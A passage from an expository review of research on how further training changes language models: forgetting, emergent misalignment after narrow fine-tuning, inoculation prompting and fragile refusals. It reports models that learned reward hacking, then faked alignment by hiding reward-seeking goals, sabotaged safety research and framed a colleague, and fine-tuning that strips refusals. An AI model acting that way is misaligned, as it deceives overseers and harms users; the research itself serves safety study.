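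The networks differed even more between the two studies than the people did. The two garden rules were unrelated, like the opposite rules on the ring, and people mostly kept the rules in each pair separate. The networks also kept the opposite ring rules separate, but they completely forgot the first garden rule. Each plant on the ring had its own input, whereas the garden networks received much the same trees in both tasks and had to give different answers to them. Whether people and networks behave alike can therefore depend on how the experimenter presents the task.

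The order of training can reverse the effect of task similarity. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) taught 54 people two tasks, mixed together, about whether a seed would grow. One task was based on water and light and the other on the seed's location. People whose tasks shared an underlying structure did worse in training (60% correct) than people whose tasks had different structures (67%), though the gap shrank with practice. In a follow-up, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that a shared structure helped when people learned the tasks in blocks, but only if the water-and-light task came first. Neural network models reproduced the results of both studies.

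### From small tasks to retrained models

None of these experiments tested a disposition such as honesty. The ring experiment took about 35 minutes, so its participants practised rule A only briefly before they had to learn another rule. The experiments also left little time for the brain to consolidate what it had learned. Habibi and colleagues did retest their participants after 24 hours, but found no improvement from sleep.

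The networks were tiny, and most started from random weights. Holton and colleagues confirmed their main results in a slightly more complex kind of network, but left larger ones to future work. The size of the starting weights made their networks rich or lazy, and it has no direct counterpart in the brain. A language model begins fine-tuning with pretrained weights, so these experiments don't show whether it would be rich or lazy.

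In the 30° group, interference was complete in the rich networks but absent in about half of the people, and few people were near the average. Lumpers would have been a fairly good guide to the rich networks, and splitters to the lazy ones. But anyone using people to predict a network's behaviour would have needed to know whether the network was rich or lazy before choosing which people to compare it with.

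## How much do large language models forget in further training?

Unlike the small networks in the garden and ring experiments, a large language model usually keeps most of its knowledge and skills in further training. How much it loses varies widely with the training, from about 1% to 29% of test questions in one large comparison.

### Counting what a model forgets

Researchers usually measure forgetting by comparing a model's average score on a test before and after training. An average can hide losses, because it stays the same if the model forgets one American president and learns another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models' answers question by question. If a model's score falls from 80 to 70 on a test of 100 questions, for example, it may have gone from right to wrong on 15 questions and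 from wrong to right on 5. The paper counts the 15 as forgetting.

Some of those 15 may never have been knowledge, since a model can guess right on a multiple-choice test. The researchers assume that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. With four options, one guess in four succeeds, so 20 wrong answers suggest about 6.7 lucky ones. After training, the model gets 30% of questions wrong, so about 30% of the lucky answers, or 2, should turn wrong by chance. Subtracting these from the 15 leaves 13. In general, for questions with k options:

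share that turns wrong by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. Without it, two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to show 25% forgetting, though neither knew any of the answers.

Harmon's team used this method to test nearly 30 pairs of models, with up to 32 billion weights, on about 100 sets of questions. The table gives the range across models at each stage. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem in writing before answering.

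| Training | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics (one model) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

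Most of the models lost fewer than 10% of the questions, and many gained more than they lost. A Llama model with 8 billion weights lost the most. After training on a large mathematics dataset, it lost 28.8% of the questions, more than half of those it had answered correctly before. One model lost only 1.3% and gained only 1.4%, so its training seems to have changed very little.

The losses were also uneven across subjects. Instruction tuning made another Llama model lose correct answers to 25.3% of the questions in a small category about sport and films, but only 5.9% in science and technology. It gained correct answers to 19.3% of the questions in mathematics.

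This is far less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning suggests. Much of that research trains a model on separate tasks one after another, as McCloskey and Cohen did with their sums. Developers who want a useful assistant usually train on a broader mixture, so the model still gets some practice at its old abilities.

### What knowledge tests miss

A model can keep its knowledge and still become worse to use. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested what models can do, how they behave by default and how reliably they carry out instructions. They trained seven assistants with 4 billion to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material mixed with general material. One method was instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The other was direct preference optimisation, in which a model sees two answers to the same request and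 learns to favour the better one.

After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored slightly higher than before on a broad knowledge test and on a test of following instructions, but its score on tasks in several languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this drop.

Default behaviour often changed more than knowledge did. Instruction fine-tuning on the legal material lowered the Gemma models' scores for knowledge and skills by 11.3%. It also made their answers 39.3% less wordy and reduced their willingness to attempt requests with missing information by 54.9%. The Qwen models changed much less in these respects. A shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, so some of this drift is a change in default behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

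The training method made a large difference to how much models forgot. In a comparison under matched conditions, scores fell by 12.7% on average after instruction fine-tuning and by 2.7% after preference optimisation. Instruction fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' instruction-following scores by 13.5%, but a later round of preference optimisation brought them back to within 1.7% of the original.

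### Learning from one's own answers

Training methods differ in where their examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction fine-tuning, they usually come from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates the answers that the developer rewards or penalises. Examples generated by the model being trained are called on-policy data.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. Supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. On arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4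 elsewhere, while reinforcement learning gained 60.4, again with no loss elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so the researchers changed one at a time. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it mostly made no difference. A simpler reinforcement learning method learned less but forgot about as little. The important difference was that the model learned from its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

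Supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this mathematically for a simple classifier. The classifier learns the style of the examples as well as their content, and the adjustments it makes to match the style can disturb correct answers on earlier tasks. In the setting the paper analyses, reinforcement learning avoids this because it has no particular style to copy.

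### How far the model moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers from those of the original. They measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Suppose the original model answers a certain request formally half the time and casually half the time, and after training it answers formally 90% of the time. The divergence depends on which model comes first:

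- Forward, KL(original‖new) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51
- Reverse, KL(new‖original) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

If the new model stopped giving casual answers altogether, the forward divergence would be infinite, but the reverse would rise to only 0.69. The forward direction therefore penalises a model much more heavily than the reverse does for dropping something it used to do.

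A task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the original model. For example, a question might have two correct answers, A and B, and the original model might give A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, the new model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, and the reverse divergence is 0.22. Training on a teacher that always answers B would move the model to 100% B, which is just as correct but has a reverse divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld's team proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully correct solution that the model can represent.

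They tested the idea on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, trained to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools, and on a robot model trained to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but weakened those abilities. Across the language models, forward divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

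The researchers tested this more thoroughly in a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how well it still recognised clothes. Forward divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%. They also worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so supervised fine-tuning isn't harmful in itself.

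Movement on the new task is an odd predictor of losses on old ones. *TMS* (2026) proves a more direct link. It shows that the average change in a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed the average of √(2 · KL) over the test's own prompts. If the KL divergence on every old prompt were 0.02, the old score could change by at most 0.2. But this guarantee requires measuring divergence on the old prompts. Shenfeld's team measured it on the new ones, and they acknowledge that they can't yet explain why that predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between new-task divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

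### A theory of the difference

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a much simpler model to explain why the two methods differ. The model gives old answers with probability β and new answers otherwise. It can already produce both kinds perfectly, so training only has to set β.

Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimises the forward divergence from the new answers to the model, which in the simplest case is −ln(1 − β). Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence from the model to a target that includes some old answers. The table shows both quantities when half of the target's answers are old:

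| Share of old answers, β | Supervised fine-tuning, new examples only | Reinforcement learning, half-old target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

Supervised fine-tuning keeps improving by this measure until the model no longer gives the old answers, even though it could still give them perfectly. Reinforcement learning stops when old and new answers each make up the intended half. It can also distort the content of the old answers, but only to the extent that they overlap with the new ones, and this effect shrinks exponentially as the two move apart.

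The setup of the comparison favours reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning target contains old answers and the supervised examples don't. When the developer mixes in old examples, supervised fine-tuning keeps old answers in the same proportion as in the mix. The theory also has no separate prompts, so old and new answers compete directly, whereas a real language model can learn to answer a legal question differently without changing its answer to a sum.

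The result also depends on the kind of model. Chen and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a model that could represent only one cluster of answers, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. It caused less when the model had separate clusters for old and new answers, which is probably closer to a real language model.

### Changing fewer numbers

Developers can also limit how the weights change. A language model keeps many of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves such a matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

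W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers. The developer can restore the old model by removing B · A. But while B · A is in place, it acts on every input that passes through the matrix, so the model can still lose old behaviour.

Thede and colleagues trained models on legal material at different ranks. Those trained at a lower rank forgot less but also learned less law. Merging the trained model's weights with the original's led to the same trade-off. Harmon and colleagues had less success with merging. It helped a little when training had moved the weights by 1.8% of their overall size, but damaged the models when training had moved them by 20% or 87%.

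### Lost or only hidden?

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it still has the knowledge to answer it correctly. Harmon's team inspected individual answers and found that some models trained on code put the right answer inside a program, where the marking software missed it. Others replied with a number when the test required a letter. Much of the apparent forgetting in the code models disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which lost abilities came back after a little retraining or with a carefully chosen prompt.

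*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching Qwen models twenty facts one after another. Learning later facts sometimes stopped a model from using an earlier one, but a trace of the earlier fact could remain in the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Facts can be recovered even after deliberate attempts to remove them. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

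Hidden knowledge, like the adoptees' traces of Korean, still counts as lost if the question is how the learner will ordinarily behave. But its survival suggests that further training often changes how a model uses its abilities more than it changes the abilities themselves.

### Learning after release

Most AI agents still run on fixed weights, but several papers from the second half of 2026 examine how models might learn after release. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), models continued pretraining on text from after their original data ended. Their accuracy on questions about the earlier period also rose in five cases out of six. The paper argues that earlier research was too pessimistic because it mostly assumed that successive datasets had nothing in common.

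*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of keeping a model up to date, including changes to its prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the model's current answers (on-policy data) adapted best when facts changed. Training on such data may also protect what a model already knows, but the method was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

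An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) wrote short notes on what it learned from each task and looked them up when relevant, rather like a person with amnesia who relies on a notebook. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of a version without notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it was also given the correct solution after a failure. This method can't cause forgetting in the weights, and deleting the notes would restore the original agent.

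### Does this support the sensitivity premise?

For knowledge and skills, the sensitivity premise holds under some kinds of training and fails under others. The same Llama model lost 38.5 points on other tasks when it learned from another model's answers, but lost nothing when it learned from its own. Both cases involved a neural network trained by gradient descent, so that fact alone is a poor guide to how much a model will forget.

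The evidence is strongest for on-policy data, because two teams compared training methods on the same models and tasks. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they compared published models that also differed in their starting points and data.

The evidence on model size and breadth of data is more mixed. In Harmon's study, instruction tuning made a code model with 3 billion weights lose 13.0% of the questions, while one with 32 billion lost 8.4%. Models trained only on mathematics or code also tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. Thede and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect, and that replacing their legal mixture with general material reduced some losses but increased others. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether their finding holds for the most advanced models.

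The insecure-code model learned through supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples it hadn't written. A language model would probably forget a lot under those conditions, so this model's behaviour shouldn't be taken as typical of how networks respond to further training.

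## When does narrow training change a language model's general character?

The insecure-code model is the strongest case for the sensitivity premise, because a little training on one subject changed its behaviour on many others. Researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in other models and with other kinds of data. Some of their findings concern how much a model changes, meaning how often it gives harmful answers and on how many subjects. Others concern the kind of change, such as whether the model has become malicious or has only lost the restraint it learned in post-training. Someone could correctly predict how much a model will change and be quite wrong about the kind of change, or the reverse.

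### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in full. After training on the 6,000 flawed answers, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests, though it had rarely done so before.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and how to make money quickly. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent answers.

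The fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate of 20% comes from these eight questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Nature's *Peer Review File* for the paper also gives results from a follow-up study by James Chua and others, who mostly used bad advice instead of bad code:

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
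| Security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | – | 48% |

How much a model appears to change also depends on the test. GPT-4o's lower rate of about 6% comes from 48 other questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, and a referee noted that the other models' rates on these were around 3% or less. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 did much worse on these questions, and that the exact size of the effect mattered less than its existence. That is a reasonable defence of the discovery, but predicting what a retrained model will do also requires knowing the size of the effect.

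The form of a question also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers that a model had produced after being told to be evil, so numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. The resulting model gave the most misaligned answers when the researchers worded their questions like the training examples. The insecure-code models likewise gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a code format.

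### The same code for a different reason

Control models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the important factor is the intent that the model perceives behind the answers. An assistant that secretly adds a flaw to a customer's program is deceiving the customer, while one that gives the same flaw to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful.

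A referee proposed a less human explanation, which doesn't require the model to perceive deception. The mention of a class might act as a strong cue that ties the insecure code to one setting, so the behaviour doesn't appear in others. The researchers answered that many kinds of bad advice also cause broad misalignment, and that subtle errors cause slightly more of it than obvious ones. This makes sinister vocabulary an unlikely cause, but it doesn't fully answer the point about cues.

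The result of the security-class control may also depend on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the plain insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the security-class version, so the educational framing did not help. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose. Both rates are low, and the effect is generally weaker in small models, so this doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o. But the most important control has less support across models than the effect itself.

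### Learning to cheat on tests

Few developers would deliberately train an assistant on sabotage, but they do use reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where a model can earn the reward by fooling the tests instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in realistic training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat in that study went on to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research.

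Owain Evans of Truthful AI, who was not one of the researchers, described the study in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The researchers had the model work on a real codebase for safety research, and it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. This is more serious than an offensive answer to a question about dinner parties, because the model acted against the people it was working for.

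Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its instructions included hints about both tricks. In the training runs where it learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and its misalignment on other tasks rose along with the cheating. In one such task, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

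Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers usually does little damage to its other abilities. These models also learned from their own answers, but their general conduct got worse. A training method that preserves a model's abilities therefore doesn't necessarily preserve its dispositions, at least when the training rewards bad conduct.

### Giving permission to cheat

MacDiarmid's team found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the broader misalignment, although the model still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny found the same, with models that had permission to cheat scoring about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never cheated. A different replication, by Satvik Golechha and others, found no measurable benefit in the models it tested, so the method doesn't always work.

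The method is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied it in supervised fine-tuning. They added a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) to each training example and left it out when they tested the model. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model answered in English during testing, though often still in capitals.

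Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misaligned answers that models gave after learning from insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt without the mention of errors did not, so the effect depends on the prompt's content.

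Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the bad answers less surprising. Suppose the training answer is a single word, to which the model gives probability p. The error is −ln p, and gradient descent pushes up the model's score for that word in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 1%, the push is 0.99. If a prompt about being evil raises p to 90%, the push is only 0.1, so training changes the weights much less. Similarly, an audience has little reason to revise its opinion of an actor who reads a villain's lines from a script.

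But a model can still be misaligned in situations that resemble its training. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers when a test prompt told them they wrote insecure code. Models trained on the educational version showed a similar pattern, which supports the referee's point about cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models under several system prompts. Inoculation therefore reduces how far the misalignment spreads but doesn't always remove it.

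The timing of the permission also matters. Jose and Stastny tried to give it in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37–0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25–0.36 for the others. In this case, the model's favourable answers about reward hacking were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character.

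### Why doesn't the model learn only the narrow lesson?

A model could fit the insecure code by becoming malicious in general or by becoming malicious only when it writes code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* argues that gradient descent favours the general solution, even though the narrow one requires a smaller change in behaviour.

The researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's answers have moved. With this penalty, a model learned the bad behaviour in one field without becoming broadly misaligned, which showed that a narrow solution exists. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more stable under small disturbances. It also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text, which suggests that pretraining had already made general badness a useful distinction.

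Evans gave Qureshi a less technical version of this argument, in which the training changes the personality of an assistant that the model simulates. An assistant that is malicious about Python code but otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and pretraining text contains few like it. Generally bad characters are more common there, so the training produces one more easily.

If the general solution is easier to reach, ordinary changes to the training procedure should rarely lead to the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. This fits the account, but the test covered only one dataset and one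 model, and other changes to the training might lead to the narrow solution.

Very small changes to the weights can also produce the general solution. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it with a single rank-one adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this means adjusting 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The paper also found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

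In a pre-registered survey conducted before the original results were public, experts failed to predict that such training would cause broad misalignment. This is good evidence that expert intuition about fine-tuning was poor, but it doesn't show where the intuition came from. The experts may have imagined a human programmer or reasoned from earlier experiments with networks.

The general-solution account mainly explains how much of a model's behaviour changes. It gives a reason for a bad lesson to spread, but not for a model trained on flawed code to become malicious instead of generally careless.

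### Has the model taken on a different character?

On a second account, the training brings out a character the model could already simulate, as one would expect if post-training selects among characters learned in pretraining. OpenAI's researchers found internal features that fit this account, including one they named "toxic persona". A model they trained sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

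Evans described an experiment in which his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as his favourite music and soup. Each fact could be true of many people, but together they fitted only Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and to express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the training data. Forgetting alone can't explain this result, because the new views were specific and came from knowledge the model already had.

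*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for such a character inside a model before any harmful training. The researcher had the model read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences lay along similar directions in medicine, finance, sport and code, and these directions together form the persona subspace.

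Removing this subspace during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate almost unchanged, at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have left it unable to act as a reckless adviser of any kind, which would prevent it from learning to give the bad advice as well as from becoming more broadly misaligned. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The model may produce the rest through other mechanisms, or removal may work less well at that stage.

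*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the idea that narrow training gives a model an evil character, partly by comparing models trained on insecure code with models instructed to be evil. The trained models gave more evil answers when prompts resembled the training data. Models that were only following an evil prompt showed no such pattern on average, but they differed widely. In Olmo, one of the four models, the pattern was about as strong with the evil prompt as after the training.

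Li and colleagues also found that different training sets did not always produce the same internal change. In Olmo, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was similar to the one after training on bad financial advice, but almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

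These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil character fully takes over in every case. They don't rule out several bad characters, or one that appears more readily in some situations, just as a person's character shows more in some conversations than in others.

### Has the model lost its inhibitions?

Fine-tuning may damage the restraint that post-training put in place rather than add malice. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the insecure-code model is closer to the text predictor it was before it became an assistant. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the paper's own copy of the model proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers". It also gave religious opinions in the first person and played a convincing drunk. GPT-4o rated its answers as much more likely to be human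 than those of the original model.

If this is right, the model mostly loses old behaviour, and its harmful answers come from what it had already learned from its pretraining text. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues found that, question by question, the scores of misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that removing a model's refusals in one narrow field can also cause emergent misalignment.

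The controls fit this account less well. Betley and colleagues trained other models to comply with harmful requests, which removes a major inhibition. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually refused explicitly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones. The replication post acknowledges that the model trained on secure code also became less coherent without becoming malicious. In a comment on the post, one of the original researchers asked for a test of whether the insecure-code model was more human than these controls, since a comparison with the original GPT-4o alone could not settle the question.

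Base models provide a stronger test of whether the misalignment comes from damage to post-training, because they haven't had any. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base Qwen model on insecure code and found much more misalignment than after training on secure code. The model answered everything with code, so they put their questions inside a programming task. A referee objected that this was too similar to the training data. The researchers replied that many of the answers were harmful in ways unrelated to security flaws, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves.

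Lowered inhibition probably contributes in some models, but it can't be the whole explanation. It also isn't clear why training on number lists would damage a model's restraint only when the numbers have sinister associations, as the evil numbers do.

### False answers that harm nobody

Training data can cause misalignment without being harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training data was about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

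The researchers think the cause is a conflict between what a model believes and what it learns to assert. After training, the models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in multiple-choice questions. A simpler possibility is that more absurd answers are also more surprising to the model, so training on them may just change the weights more.

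A second experiment makes the simpler explanation less convincing. The researchers took 12 facts about recent events and fine-tuned models on two sets of answers that gave a false version of each. To produce the first set, they told a model to assert the falsehood. To produce the second, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the second set caused less misalignment. Models that still represented the true fact more strongly after training were usually more misaligned.

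In these experiments, a model that comes to believe a false statement changes less in character, and becomes less misaligned, than one that learns to say what it doesn't believe. This resembles the difference between a mistaken person and a liar, but "belief" here means probabilities and patterns of internal activity, and the models needn't experience any conflict.

Such training data would be hard to detect beforehand. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, though it caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. Measuring how strongly the data expressed traits such as dishonesty showed that both versions were false, but not which would cause more misalignment.

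### How far the harm spreads

Even badly affected models give many normal answers. Li and colleagues tried to predict which of 822 prompts would get harmful ones. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and each could plausibly receive an evil answer. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt and compared it with the average for the training data. They measured the distance between the two as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

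After fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were was −0.73. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts. Using a different method on individual questions, Zhang and colleagues could explain 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores from the model's activity before training. So the spread can be partly predicted by looking inside the model, but not by judging whether two subjects would seem related to a human.

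The form of the training data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and artistic tastes as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a test question could also change the answers greatly, even though the meaning stayed almost the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behaviour was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that differences in answer length could distort conclusions about whether misalignment was permanent.

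This qualifies both parts of the sensitivity premise. Character can change easily, but usually after training on data that is mostly or entirely bad. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad examples, at least 75% of the code had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment, though only 25% of the medical advice had to be bad. Character can also change widely, with harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, but these answers are often a minority and become less common as questions get further from the training data.

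Mixing in good data doesn't always remove the problem. Evans told Qureshi about a model that his team trained mostly on normal recipes, along with some seafood recipes that contained poisonous ingredients. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. The bad behaviour had spread beyond cooking, but only where the sea came up, so a safety test that never mentioned the sea would have missed it.

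## Which dispositions of a language model survive further training?

Further training on bad data can make a model broadly misaligned, but training on harmless data can also make it lose good behaviour. Refusals of dangerous requests are especially easy to weaken. Tendencies from pretraining are much harder to remove, and some bad behaviours remain after developers appear to have corrected them.

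### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that refusals are fragile. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions. The table shows how many answers got the worst possible score before and after one pass through the data.

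| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Openly harmful examples weakened the model's restraint far more. Only 100 of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%, so the harmless data had removed only part of that restraint. The effect also varied by topic, and requests about malware and fraud were among those the model complied with most often.

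Mixing in examples of the old behaviour helped less here than it does with forgotten text. When the researchers added 250 examples of safe answers to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. They point out that the model had learned its restraint through reinforcement learning, which a few hundred written examples may not replace. They suggest that the model may have lost that restraint because it forgot its safety training, or because training only on helpful answers made it favour helping over refusing.

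### Why refusals are so easy to lose

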